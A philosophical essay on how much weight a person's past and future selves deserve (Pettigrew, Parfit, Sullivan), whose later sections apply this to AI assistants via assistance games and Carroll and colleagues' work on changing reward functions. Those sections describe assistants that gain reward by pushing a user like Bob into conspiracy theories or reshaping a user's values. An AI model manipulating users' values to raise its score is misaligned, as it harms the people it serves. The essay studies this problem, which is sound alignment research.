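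Satisfaction is a poor substitute for values, because Aneri could be as satisfied in ten years as she is now while wanting quite different things. *Realism and Illusion in Americans' Temporal Views of Their Life Satisfaction* found that satisfaction changed little among 3,793 adults over eight to ten years, although young adults had expected to become more satisfied. This finding doesn't show whether their values stayed the same.

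In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change on average between the ages of 15 and 90. Participants thought personality traits changed less than nearly all the other characteristics. In long-term surveys covering 166,971 people in four countries, these traits changed about as much as life satisfaction, health and income, and often more. Participants were judging people in general, not their own futures, but anyone who thinks personality hardly changes will probably underestimate how much their own will change.

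These studies make it likely that people also underestimate changes in their own values. Aneri may not make this mistake, because she already expects to change. The study of police trainees also gives her some reason to think she might change less than she expects. If she gives her present and later selves equal weight, she should join the police only if her credence that she would change is above 4/7, or about 0.57. The evidence is too imprecise to settle whether her credence should be above this threshold.

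## How much weight past and future selves should get

Even if Aneri knew exactly how police work would change her, and could measure all her selves' desires on one scale, she would still have to choose how much weight to give each self. Pettigrew thinks rationality requires only that the weights sum to 1, so she could rationally weight her selves in favour of either job.

Decision theorists often stop there, because they see their job as stating what rationality requires. Pettigrew goes on to look for considerations that could make some weights more reasonable than others. He builds on Parfit's idea that people have reason to care more about the selves they are more strongly connected to. Two selves may be connected because one made sacrifices that benefited the other, or because they share memories, beliefs or values.

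### Values a person has given up

For years, Blandine wanted to play in a band and explore emotion through music. Two weeks ago her values flipped, and she now cares most about particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a new band and a university offers her a place to study physics. Parfit described a similar case from his own life. When he was young he wanted above all to be a poet, whether or not the desire lasted, and he asked if he had any reason to write poems once it had gone. The philosopher Richard Hare imagined being offered a job as an engine driver, his boyhood ambition, when he was about to start a doctorate in Greek literature.

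The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. In terms of the aggregate rule, his view is that every past self should get zero weight in every decision, so a single good counterexample would refute it.

Brandt considered a case that he credited to Parfit and James Griffin. Bill has been an atheist all his life and has always valued facing death without religious comfort. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. If his past values count for nothing, he should call one, a conclusion many people find hard to accept. Brandt replied that Bill's new desire is not "ideal" and can be ignored. But Pettigrew points out that if Bill must ignore both his old values and his new ones, he has no values left to base his decision on.

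Pettigrew suspects that Bill's values haven't changed, and that he is tempted to act against his atheism because he is terrified. If so, he has a reason not to call the priest that doesn't depend on the past. Pettigrew contrasts him with Brenda, an atheist who is converted by spending days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*. She is fatally injured on the way home and asks for a priest. Few people would object to her request, because her values really have changed. This explanation of Bill's case works as long as he feels torn. If he called for the priest calmly and gladly, he would be much more like Brenda, and it would be harder to insist that his earlier self should overrule him.

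### What Blandine owes her younger self

Pettigrew finds a better counterexample by starting with two people. Roshni's grandmother did hard manual work to pay for her daughter's schooling, and later gave up painting and country walks to teach Roshni poetry, music and mathematics. The grandmother, who has just died, never said she hoped Roshni would go to university, but Roshni knows she did. Roshni leans very slightly against going. Most people would think her grandmother's wishes and sacrifices were a perfectly good reason to go.

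From cases like this, Pettigrew draws the Beneficiary Principle: someone who has justly benefited from certain kinds of sacrifice by another person ought to give that person's preferences some weight. He then applies it to a person's past and present selves. Blandine's younger self stayed at home to study while her friends went out, and she would not have been offered the place to study physics without that work. So Blandine ought to give her younger self's love of music some weight.

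The principle resembles one that H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls used to justify taxation. On their view, people who benefit when others restrain themselves under the rules of a shared scheme owe those others the same restraint. Pettigrew drops the requirement of a shared scheme. If a few people sacrifice their careers by speaking out against sexual harassment, without coordinating, those who benefit may still owe them something. He also thinks the beneficiaries owe attention to their benefactors' preferences, which need not include a wish that others make the same sacrifice.

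The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick objected that people can't create debts by handing out benefits nobody asked for. If someone throws a book into your house, they can't demand payment for it. Pettigrew replies that under Nozick's own theory, a person who takes unowned land can impose a duty on others, without their consent, to keep off it. He adds that an obligation can be real even if nobody may enforce it, like the obligation not to be unkind to one's friends.

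Pettigrew admits that familiar duties of this kind, such as rescuing a drowning child, mostly require people to do what they should want to do anyway. The Beneficiary Principle requires more, because Blandine has to consider a preference she no longer has and needn't have. For a closer comparison, he imagines captives who take turns making decisions for the whole group. Whoever is in charge should surely consider what the others want. A person's selves also take turns making decisions. But the captive in charge owes the others this consideration whether or not they have sacrificed anything. If the comparison works, it therefore supports giving some weight to every self, including the boy who wanted to drive trains. It also works better for later selves, who will have to live with the decision, than for past ones, who won't.

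Another worry is moral blackmail. Suppose Nat does Neil a series of favours so that Neil will feel obliged to do what Nat wants. Pettigrew says that Nat has made an investment rather than a sacrifice, as a company does when it trains an employee and hopes to profit from her skills. An act counts as a sacrifice only if the person doesn't expect compensation and wouldn't receive any even if their intentions were fulfilled. Roshni's grandmother therefore made a sacrifice if she taught Roshni so that Roshni could choose university, but not if she taught her so that Roshni would go.

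This definition handles Nat's case but causes trouble in Blandine's. She practised because she wanted to be a musician, and studied partly so that she could earn a living while she made music. If her plans had worked out, she would have got what she wanted, so by Pettigrew's definition she was investing. He answers that we might imagine she did it to give her later self a good choice of careers. In that case the principle applies, but few teenagers practise the guitar for that reason. The definition also has the odd result that the more single-mindedly the young Blandine worked for a life in music, the less her present self owes her.

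Roshni's case also differs from Blandine's in an important way, because Roshni's grandmother valued education until she died, whereas Blandine gave up her love of music herself. Pettigrew replies that Blandine's earlier selves also kept their values until they ceased to exist, much as the grandmother did. This reply depends more on treating the selves as separate than the aggregate rule does. Someone who agrees with Korsgaard that Blandine is a single agent throughout can say that she owed the debt to herself and has released herself from it.

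Where the principle applies, Pettigrew thinks the minimum weight depends on the size of the sacrifice. A student owes more to a benefactor who remortgaged their house to pay her fees than to one who barely noticed the cost. The obligation is weaker if the beneficiary never sought the benefit or couldn't refuse it, but the minimum weight stays the same. He is less sure whether the size of the benefit matters. If two strangers spend an afternoon looking for your lost son and only one finds him, you still seem to owe them equally. Yet it would be strange to owe a great deal for an enormous effort that hardly helped.

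A small weight for the past will rarely change a decision. Suppose Blandine's younger self rated the band at 10 and physics at 2, but she now rates them at 3 and 9 and expects to keep doing so. She should join the band only if her younger self has more than 3/7 of the total weight. If she now rated the band at 8.5 instead of 3, a weight of just over 1/17 would be enough. Like Roshni, she would already be almost undecided, and an obligation to her younger self could reasonably settle the choice.

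### Caring less about distant selves

Most people would rather have something good soon than wait for it. The risk that they won't live to enjoy it explains only a small part of this impatience. Pettigrew points out that someone who preferred one block of chocolate today to two next week purely because of that risk would have to think they had a 50 per cent chance of dying within the week.

Parfit offered another justification, arguing that a person's special reason to care about their future depends partly on psychological connectedness. This is the number of memories, beliefs, intentions, character traits and other states that link them to their later self. Since these links usually weaken over time, it can be rational to care less about the more distant future. Sullivan (2014), in *Featured Philosop-her*, illustrates the idea with $100 that could buy a nice dinner tomorrow or, if invested,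 a jet ski in thirty-four years. On Parfit's view, she may have reason to care more about the woman who eats the dinner than about the old lady on the jet ski.

In *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice*, Bartels and Rips found that people discounted rewards less over periods in which they felt more connected to their later selves. This helps explain why people are impatient, but Parfit claimed that such impatience can also be justified.

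Pettigrew applies the argument to a later self's values as well as its pleasures. If Aneri may care less about how things go for a self who will share few of her memories and beliefs, she may also give less weight to what that self wants.

To turn connectedness into a discount rate, Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, imagines a woman called Alice whose links to her later selves are of two kinds, memories and character traits. Each day she loses half of the memories that still connect her to today and a fifth of the traits. These rates are much too fast to be realistic, but they keep the arithmetic simple. If the two kinds count equally, then

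connectedness after *T* days = 0.5 × 0.5^*T* + 0.5 × 0.8^*T*

| Days from now | Memories left | Traits left | Connectedness | As a share of the day before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 | |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 25% | 64% | 0.445 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 51.2% | 0.319 | 0.72 |

If Alice's concern follows her connectedness, she values a benefit in two days 0.68 times as much as the same benefit tomorrow, and a benefit in three days 0.72 times as much as one in two days. A day's delay therefore matters less to her the further away it is. Ahmed compares her to a lump of matter that is half polonium and half uranium. The polonium soon decays, leaving almost nothing but uranium, which decays very slowly. Constantine and Patience became less impatient about distant delays for the same mathematical reason.

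### How Alice loses on both days

Ahmed argues that a person who discounts this way will accept trades that leave her worse off. He exaggerates the numbers to make the loss easy to see. Suppose Alice always values a benefit two days away 0.2 times as much as the same benefit one day away, and a benefit three days away 0.8 times as much as the same one two days away. On Monday, she expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday.

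| | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Before any trade | 60 | 60 |
| After Monday's trade: 20 of Wednesday's units for 30 more on Thursday | 40 | 90 |
| After Tuesday's trade: 40 of Thursday's units for 10 more on Wednesday | 50 | 50 |

On Monday, 30 units on Thursday are worth 0.8 × 30 = 24 units on Wednesday to her, so she gives up 20 units on Wednesday to get them. By Tuesday, Wednesday is only a day away, and 40 units on Thursday are worth 0.2 × 40 = 8 units on Wednesday, so she trades them for 10 units on Wednesday. She ends up with 10 fewer units on both Wednesday and Thursday.

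Alice will accept both trades even if she foresees the loss. If she refuses Monday's trade, she will still accept Tuesday's and end up with 70 units on Wednesday and 20 on Thursday. By her Monday preferences, that is worth 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 86, while accepting both trades is worth 50 + 0.8 × 50 = 90. To avoid the loss, she would have to prevent her Tuesday self from trading.

With the milder rates of 0.72 and 0.68, the loss is much smaller but still certain. Starting with 100 units on each day, Alice might swap 35 of Wednesday's units for 50 of Thursday's, then swap 50.5 of Thursday's for 34.75 of Wednesday's. She would end up with 99.75 on Wednesday and 99.5 on Thursday.

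Parfit also thought that people have reason to care about selves linked to them by an unbroken chain of strong connections, even if few direct links remain. Ahmed shows that the problem remains when this reason is added. The chain never breaks within a normal life, so it acts like a third kind of link that never decays, and distant delays still matter less than near ones.

Alice could avoid being led into a loss if she became more patient at exactly the right rate as time passed. Ahmed objects that having lived longer is no reason for her to care more about her future. Pettigrew replies that a person's concern may reasonably vary from day to day. Alice will remember the day her first child is born much better than an ordinary Tuesday, so on that day she will be more strongly connected to her self on the following day. But he concedes that she could have a run of ordinary days, and that she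 can then be led into a loss.

Pettigrew denies that this makes her irrational because, as with the theatre-goer who paid twice for a ticket, no other set of preferences would do better in every situation. He contrasts this with inconsistent beliefs. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident that Andi is under five feet tall but only 40 per cent confident that Andi is under six. She will pay £9 for a bet that returns £10 if Andi is under five feet, and accept £4 for a bet that costs her £10 if Andi is under six feet. She loses at least £5 whatever Andi's height. Work by the statistician Mark Schervish helps to show that some other set of levels of confidence would serve her better on average over all the bets she might face, whatever the facts about Andi. But that average requires a fixed measure of how good each result is, and people whose preferences change don't have one.

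This is a good reply to the charge of irrationality, but, as with the tickets, Alice still has a reason to guard against such trades.

The same problem arises for anyone who always gives their present self extra weight. In her first week of police training, Aneri might pay for a course that leads to a post with more independence, then pay again to get out of it once her values had changed. But people choosing careers rarely face a series of trades designed to exploit them, so the danger is a weak reason to give up unequal weights.

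### The case for equal weights

If Aneri gave every self in a possible life the same weight, and kept those weights over time, she could not be led into losses of this kind. Equal weights also seem fair, because being the self who is choosing doesn't seem like a good reason to count for more.

The philosophical tradition behind this is Sidgwick's impartiality between times, or temporal neutrality. Scheffler notes that Rawls, who disagreed with Sidgwick about a great deal, agreed with him about this. Sullivan defends it in her book *Time Biases* (2018), and Campbell's (2019) review of the book sets out her two main principles. The first is that a rational person always prefers the rest of their life to go as well as possible. Someone who takes a small pleasure now over a larger one later violates this principle. The second is that a rational person's preferences don't depend on arbitrary differences,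 and Sullivan thinks an event's distance in time is one of these.

Sullivan also rejects Parfit's reason for discounting. She believes that a person either survives to a later time or doesn't, and that this is what matters when planning for it. She imagines Jonathan, a stressed and outgoing lawyer who goes on a meditation retreat, where he becomes quiet and thinks only about his breathing and movements. She thinks that before he leaves, he has no less reason to care about how things will go for him there. Campbell isn't persuaded. Jonathan may have had a quiet side all along, in which case his psychological connections haven't weakened much. If the retreat did strip him of all his present goals, it is less obvious that he must care about the person he would become as much as he cares about himself now.

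An online *Book review* of *Time Biases* takes a middle position. The reviewer regards the person they will be in ten years as perhaps 75 per cent themselves, and notes that such a small discount would be hard to distinguish from none in most everyday decisions. Because people usually discount the future too much, aiming for no discount may still be a useful habit.

Even if Sullivan is right, neutrality about time doesn't by itself imply equal weights. It requires Aneri to care as much about her life at fifty as about her life next year, but it leaves open whether her present values or an officer's values should determine how well her life at fifty is going. To get equal weights, Sullivan would have to add that a difference in values is as arbitrary as a difference in dates, which is much harder to believe.

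Sullivan's treatment of the past shows how the two ideas differ. Sullivan and Preston Greene consider a person who can have 100 cookies now or 10 in an hour, and who stops caring about pleasures once they are over. After eating the 100, she will wish she had chosen the 10. So if she wants to satisfy her later preferences, she should take the 10, which is absurd. Sullivan and Greene conclude that the mistake is to discount the past. But according to Campbell, Sullivan also thinks it irrational to continue a renounced project just because of what has already gone into it. Sullivan can therefore hold that Blandine's happy evenings with a guitar still count towards how good Blandine's life has been, without giving Blandine's old ambition as much weight as her new one.

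Equal weights also require a way of counting selves. If Aneri's values change gradually, she could count one later self or five, and each extra one would reduce her present self's share. She could avoid this by giving each year the same weight. But if she has had her present values for nine years and would have an officer's values for forty, the officer's values would get 40/49 of the weight, or about 0.82, and her present values only about 0.18.

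Another objection, which Pettigrew calls the Stoic objection, is that equal weights make it too easy to abandon one's values. For example, a woman in an oppressive society can either campaign for modest reforms or learn to approve of things as they are. Her past and present selves rate life under the current regime at 2. If she campaigns, all her selves will rate the reformed society at 4. If she adapts, her future self will rate the unreformed society at 9. With equal weights, adapting scores (2 + 2 + 9)/3, or about 4.3, and campaigning scores 4, so she should adapt.

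Pettigrew suggests that one might give no weight to a self who approves of oppression, but he doesn't think that would be enough. People can also sell out in ways that harm nobody, and someone who gave all their selves equal weight would often conclude that they should. So he thinks it is often reasonable to give extra weight to the present self and to selves with similar values.

### Fernando and Fernanda

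When Pettigrew compares values, he counts only those that bear on the decision. A disagreement between two selves about whether George Eliot should be prime minister makes no difference to a choice about pensions.

Pettigrew's main test for this proposal is Fernando's pension gift. In the 2018 draft, the retired Fernando would rather leave the money to his children than give it to charity. In the 2020 book, as Burri quotes it, he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. In both versions, Pettigrew thinks Fernando should sign the agreement, because his retired self will have very different values and so should get less weight.

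Suppose Fernando now rates signing at 8 and not signing at 5, and will rate them at 4 and 9 once he retires. If only these two selves count, he should sign if his retired self has less than 3/8 of the weight. But if the retired Fernando were obsessed with portraits and rated not signing at 29 instead of 9, that self's weight would have to be below 3/28, or about 0.11. With a fixed weight, a sufficiently extreme later self would always determine the choice. Pettigrew's proposal gives a more extreme self less weight because its values are further from Fernando's present ones, and Pettigrew sees this as an advantage.

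The proposal protects the gift only if the weight falls quickly enough. In this example, the retired Fernando's preference for keeping the money grows from 5 points to 25, so his weight relative to the present Fernando's may have to fall to about a fifth of what it was. Pettigrew assumes that the lower weight will offset the stronger preference, but the idea of closeness doesn't guarantee this. Another drawback is that a later self would get less weight for caring more deeply about something, even something as harmless as gardening.

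Burri tests closeness by reversing the case. Fernanda now wants to spend a tenth of her pension on quirky portraits, but knows that when she retires she will prefer to give the money to charity. She must make a binding choice today. By Pettigrew's argument, she should choose the portraits because her present self is closest to her own values. Burri thinks it at least as reasonable for her to give her later self more weight, because its values are morally better. Parfit's Russian nobleman raises the same difficulty, since his earlier self seemed to deserve priority partly because it wanted to help the peasants.

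Pettigrew can accept this criticism without giving up the aggregate rule. He never claimed that only closeness mattered, and as Burri acknowledges, he can add that morally better preferences deserve more weight, other things being equal. If Fernanda's numbers are the reverse of Fernando's, she should commit the money to charity if her later self gets more than 3/8 of the weight, and that self's better values could be a reason to give it that much. Sullivan suggests that people already do something similar. As Campbell describes Sullivan's hypothesis, we care less about a psychologically different later self only if it seems to have less moral capacity, or less moral or social worth. The evidence for this is indirect, because the study she cites asked people whether someone who had changed for the worse was still the same person, not how much they would care about such a self.

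Alternatively, Pettigrew could keep moral reasons out of the weights. The people the charity helps have a claim on Fernanda regardless of which of her selves cares about them. If she ought to give for their sake, she ought to do so even if she will never want to. This seems a better explanation than adjusting the weights, which would make her duty to others depend on how strongly she will feel about it in thirty years.

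Franklin's choice between health charities, which he prefers now, and educational ones, which he will prefer later, is therefore a fairer test of closeness of values. Closeness favours a binding pledge to health. But it isn't obvious that he should make one, and many people would tell him to wait and let his retired self decide. If they are right, much of the appeal of Fernando's pledge comes from what the money would do for other people, and closeness is a weaker consideration than his case suggests.

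Burri's deeper complaint is that once Pettigrew allows further considerations, there may be very many of them, and they may interact in ways no formula captures. Even the three kinds of connection he discusses can conflict. Blandine's self of two weeks ago shares nearly all her memories and did much of the work she now benefits from, but its values were almost the opposite of hers. Pettigrew doesn't say how to combine these facts into a number. He can reply that Blandine often won't need an exact one, since she only has to decide whether her younger self deserves more than 3/7 of the weight, and it is hard to see how a few years of practice could justify giving it that much. His rule gives less help when a decision is closer. Burri still recommends the book to people facing such choices, on the grounds that no work in decision theory could do much better.

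## What an AI assistant would optimise under each rule

Someone can choose a career without writing down how much weight their later selves get, but the developers of an AI assistant can't avoid the question so easily. They usually train a system to maximise a numerical score, called a reward function. If the score depends on what the user wants, it has to depend on what they want at a particular time, or at several times, each with some weight. Developers who never think about this still make a choice by collecting people's judgements at one moment rather than another.

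### Assistance games

One response is to have the machine learn the reward function. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives three principles for such a machine in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it is uncertain at first what those preferences are, and it ultimately learns about them from what people do.

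Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues formalised this idea in 2016, in a model now usually called an assistance game. A person and an assistant share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The assistant starts with credences about the possible reward functions, updates them by watching the person, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. If it is unsure whether the person would welcome a drastic action, it will often do better by asking first.

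To learn from behaviour, the assistant needs a theory of how preferences lead to choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the most common one, Boltzmann rationality, on which people tend to choose what they value more but sometimes slip:

probability of choosing *c* ∝ exp(*β* × expected utility of *c*)

*β* represents how reliably a person picks the better option. At 0 they choose at random, and as it rises they come closer to always choosing the best. Suppose *β* is 1 and Alice orders salads nine times out of ten and burgers the rest of the time. The best estimate is that she values a salad about 2.2 more than a burger, because exp(2.2) is about 9. Over the next few months, she orders burgers nine times out of ten. If the assistant fits a single reward function to both periods and weights them equally, it will estimate that she values the two meals equally, although she didn't in either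 period.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget those instructions and order fast food. If she is only giving in to a craving, her values haven't changed and the assistant still has a single reward function to find. But if she has come to care less about her health and more about enjoying her meals, there are two. The assistant can learn both by observing her further, but it can't determine from those observations which one it should optimise.

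### Russell on preferences that change

In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book for general readers, Russell warned that an algorithm that selects content to attract clicks can get more of them by making its users more predictable. He also doubted that a useful machine could leave people's preferences entirely unchanged, since it would change their experiences.

Russell suggested that machines should learn what people think about the *processes* that change preferences. Someone may believe that travel or quiet reflection tends to improve a person's preferences, without expecting it to push them in any particular direction. He distinguished this from wishing for a specific preference. A woman who wishes she wanted less cake already prefers a future in which she eats less of it, so she needs help acting on that preference.

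This works well when people agree about the process. For example, hardly anyone thinks a stream of conspiracy videos is a good way to form opinions. It helps Aneri less, because she knows how police work would change her values and may think that learning the values of a profession is a respectable way to change. Going through the process could also change her opinion of it.

In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell proposes that machines learn to predict "which life that person would prefer", while accounting for uncertainty in their predictions. For Aneri, a machine could predict perfectly and still not determine which life she prefers, because that depends on which of her selves' preferences it uses.

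*Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, a reader's review of Russell's book, suggests that a truly compatible AI would regularly ask people what they want and check that it had understood. An assistant that did this would learn when Alice had changed her mind. But if it always acted on her latest answer, it would be following the present-self rule and would order the fast food she had once asked it to refuse.

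### A reward function that can change

Carroll and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. It aims for the largest expected total reward. They add the person's "cognitive state", written *θ*, to this model. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can affect which cognitive state the person has next.

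Each step can have several scores, one for each reward function. For example, a person can judge an evening they spent when they held different values, or one that will never happen.

A cognitive state includes more than values. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer about their judgements at the time, so beliefs, moods and cravings can all affect it. Two reward functions in the model may therefore belong to the same self in Pettigrew's sense, though the examples below assume they belong to different selves.

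A situation is **normatively ambiguous** if no single way of acting is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Aneri's choice is ambiguous because conservation is best by her present values and police work is best by the values she would have as an officer. It would not be ambiguous if both sets of values favoured conservation, even if one favoured it much more strongly.

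Carroll and colleagues point out that the ambiguity remains even if the person's values are listed among the facts about the current state, alongside the time of day and the contents of the fridge. The system would then have one reward function that took those values into account, but somebody would still have to decide which values to use in judging each step. The most natural reading of the single function is that each step is judged by the values the person has at that step, which is only one of the possible rules.

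Carroll and colleagues prove that a developer who has chosen a rule can turn the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process by recording everything that happens and awarding the whole score at the end. The problem may still be hard to solve, but its objective is well defined even though the person's values change.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

At each step in their main example, an assistant can push conspiracy theories at a man called Bob or leave him alone. A push turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. If the assistant leaves him alone, he returns to his original outlook by the next step. His two reward functions are:

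| | Assistant leaves him alone | Assistant pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Original Bob would never want a push, even if he were already a conspiracy theorist, while converted Bob would always want one. The next table compares two plans over three steps under four of the paper's objectives. The privileged objective has two rows because it depends on which values the developer picks.

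| Objective | Never push | Push every time | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | 30 | −300 | Never push |
| Real-time reward | 30 | 100 | Push |
| Final reward | 30 | 300 | Push |
| Privileged reward, original Bob's values | 30 | −300 | Never push |
| Privileged reward, converted Bob's values | −300 | 300 | Push |

**Initial reward** judges every step by the values the person had at the start. It is the version of the present-self rule in which one early self decides permanently. Carroll and colleagues think that a developer comes close to it by learning someone's preferences once and then training a system to satisfy them over a long period. They imagine a therapy chatbot that learns Charlie's preferences while he approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. Under this objective, the chatbot should keep encouraging those patterns, even if Charlie would later have come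 to question them. Bob faces the same danger. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learns his preferences, it should keep pushing him towards conspiracy theories, and if he somehow recovers, it should convert him again.

**Real-time reward** scores each step by the values the person has at that step, as Bykvist does for the periods of a life. The first push scores −100 because original Bob judges it, and every later push scores 100 because converted Bob judges those. Over two steps, pushing scores −100 + 100 = 0 and leaving him alone scores 20, so the assistant should leave him alone. Over three steps, pushing scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30, so it should convert him. Original Bob dislikes the later pushes as much as the first, but his opinion of them no longer counts. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over a long period have roughly this kind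 of objective, if a click shows what the user wants when clicking.

**Final reward** applies the future-self rule, scoring every step by the values the person ends up with. It favours converting Bob even if there is only one step, because the converted Bob will rate the push at 100. Carroll and colleagues compare this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, in which people read a complete answer and then rate it. If the answer changes a reader's mind, they rate it according to their new views.

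**Privileged reward** scores every step by one set of values that the developer considers correct, either one of Bob's actual sets or an idealised version of them. Choosing original Bob's values requires a judgement about the two outlooks that can't be made from the figures alone, even though those values look like the sensible choice here. Someone who believes in a single correct set of values will naturally favour this objective. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could learn a person's fully idealised values in practice, since nobody can put the person in ideal conditions and ask.

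These rules match existing methods only loosely, because real training data mix the judgements of many people in many states of mind. A trained system may also fail to find the highest-scoring plan. But the scores show what each objective would reward.

A defender of real-time reward could say that the figures must be wrong. If original Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist for life, perhaps he should rate the first push much lower than −100, and lower still when more steps lie ahead. Carroll and colleagues reply that converted Bob could then raise his own figures to make sure the conversion went ahead, and original Bob could respond by lowering his again. Both would be voting strategically instead of reporting how much they cared. This is a good reply, but the defender is right that a single push may be a small thing to suffer and still be terrible if it changes the rest of one's life.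 Real-time reward counts only what original Bob thinks about the step he is living through, so he can express his view of the rest of his life only through that one number.

### Derek the poet

An assistant loyal to a person's initial values can still have a reason to change them, as Carroll and colleagues show with a case they adapt from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it would make him happy. He isn't pursuing it. His assistant could motivate him to, but if he became a poet, he would hate it.

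Under the initial reward rule, the assistant should get Derek to write poetry and keep encouraging him for as long as it can. Each step of his life as a poet would then score −10 by the values he has at that step. His values would change because living as a poet makes people like him stop wanting that life, not because the assistant is rewarded for changing them. A privileged reward based on his original ambition would have the same result.

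Under real-time reward, the assistant would leave Derek alone, still wishing he were a poet. Under final reward, according to Carroll and colleagues, it should encourage him at every step except the last. When the encouragement stops, he gives up poetry and his old ambition returns, so at the end he approves of years that he hated at the time.

Consulting each Derek in turn would not be enough either. The assistant could make a new plan at every step, using whatever values Derek has at the time. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may be closer to Parfit's present-aim theory than a permanent commitment to his first values would be. Under this rule, the assistant should push Derek to become a poet while he wants to be one, and let him stop once he is a poet and hates it. He then wants to be a poet again, so the assistant should push him again. Like the theatre-goer who paid twice to swap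 tickets, Derek gets what he wants at each step but has a bad time overall.

### The weighted average as an objective

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The four not yet described are meant to limit the assistant's influence, by using what would have happened without it as a baseline, by looking only one step ahead, or by requiring that every self be served at least as well as if the assistant did nothing. One of them averages over different values, but weights them by how likely the person would be to have them if left alone. None is Pettigrew's weighted average, in which the weights express how much each self should count.

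His rule fits the model easily if we treat a whole history as the outcome. A history covers everything the assistant does and every set of values the person has along the way.

score of a history = Σ over selves *i* in that history of (weight of *i*) × Σ over steps *t* of (reward for step *t* by *i*'s values)

The calculation that follows applies this formula to the figures for Bob. It appears neither in Pettigrew's work nor in the paper by Carroll and colleagues. Over three steps, the two Bobs rate the two plans like this:

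| | Original Bob | Converted Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Never push | 3 × 10 = 30 | 3 × (−100) = −300 |
| Push every time | 3 × (−100) = −300 | 3 × 100 = 300 |

Let *a* be original Bob's weight and 1 − *a* be converted Bob's. If the assistant never pushes, converted Bob never exists. Pettigrew's rule then leaves out his −300, and the plan scores 30 whatever the weights. If the assistant pushes every time, both Bobs exist and the plan scores −300*a* + 300(1 − *a*), or 300 − 600*a*. This is more than 30 if *a* is less than 0.45, so the assistant should convert Bob if his converted self deserves more than 0.55 of the weight. As long as the weights stay fixed, no mixture of pushing and leaving him alone scores better than both plans. The threshold would be the same over ten steps or a thousand.

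The answer changes if merely possible selves count too. Never pushing then scores 30*a* − 300(1 − *a*), or 330*a* − 300, because the conspiracy theorist Bob never becomes would have hated being left alone. The assistant should convert Bob if *a*, original Bob's weight, is below 20/31, or about 0.65.

| Original Bob's weight | Push every time | Never push, actual selves only | Never push, possible selves too |
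|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −120 | 30 | −69 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 30 | −135 |
| 0.3 | 120 | 30 | −201 |

If original Bob has a weight of 0.7, the assistant should leave him alone, whether the rule counts only actual selves or possible selves as well. If he has a weight of 0.3, it should convert him under both versions. With equal weights, it should leave him alone if only actual selves count and convert him if possible selves also count.

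Pettigrew's version gives the more sensible result at equal weights. Nobody suffers if Bob never becomes a conspiracy theorist, and it would be odd to show him conspiracy videos for the sake of a future self who will exist only if he watches them. If the weights are fixed and every possible self counts, the formula also becomes a kind of privileged reward, because the assistant judges every history by the same mixture of values, even if no actual Bob would ever have that mixture.

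But leaving out possible selves makes the result depend on where each scale's zero is, as it did for Aneri. If we subtract 100 from both of converted Bob's figures, he rates being left alone at −200 and a push at 0. On Pettigrew's version, pushing every time then scores −300*a*, which is never more than 30, so the assistant should leave Bob alone whatever the weights. If possible selves count, the threshold stays at 20/31. Real-time reward also depends on the zero, since pushing three times would score −100 instead of 100. Even an assistant that had learned each Bob's preferences perfectly could treat him differently depending on how its developers lined up the two scales.

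### Weights that nobody chose

In Bob's case, real-time reward gives the same result as a weighted average in which each Bob's weight is his share of the three steps. Original Bob is present for one step and converted Bob for two, so pushing every time scores 1/3 × (−300) + 2/3 × 300 = 100, which is also its real-time reward. The results match because counting original Bob's objection to all three pushes at a third of the weight is equivalent to counting his objection to one push at full weight.

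A developer who picks real-time reward is in effect weighting each self by how long it lasts, and the two approaches match whenever the same thing happens at every step. Suppose Aneri's ratings describe each year of a thirty-year career. Conservation scores 30 × 5 = 150. If police work takes *n* years to change her, the police career scores 3*n* + 10(30 − *n*), which is more than 150 if *n* is 21 or less. An assistant with this objective should steer her into the police even if she would spend the first twenty-one years of her career wishing she had chosen conservation.

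Under Pettigrew's rule, Aneri can give her present values more weight than they would get from their duration alone. With real-time reward, she could do that only by changing the figures.

### When both selves object

Carroll and colleagues have another example in which the assistant can change someone's values, but both sets of values count against it.

| | Assistant leaves the person alone | Assistant influences them |
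|---|---|---|
| Original values | 5 | 0 |
| Changed values | 25 | 20 |

Whichever values the person has, they score being left alone 5 points higher than being influenced, so there is no normative ambiguity. Yet over three steps, the plan with the highest real-time reward is to influence them twice and then stop. That plan scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, while leaving them alone throughout scores 15. The assistant gains by changing the person into someone who scores everything higher.

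A weighted average doesn't necessarily avoid this. The original self rates that plan at 0 + 0 + 5 = 5 and the changed self rates it at 20 + 20 + 25 = 65. With equal weights, the plan scores 35 on Pettigrew's version, while leaving the person alone still scores 15. If possible selves count, leaving the person alone scores (15 + 75)/2 = 45, so the assistant should do that. With fixed weights and a fixed group of selves, an average can never favour a plan that every self likes less than the alternative, which is the Pareto condition from Harsanyi's theorem.

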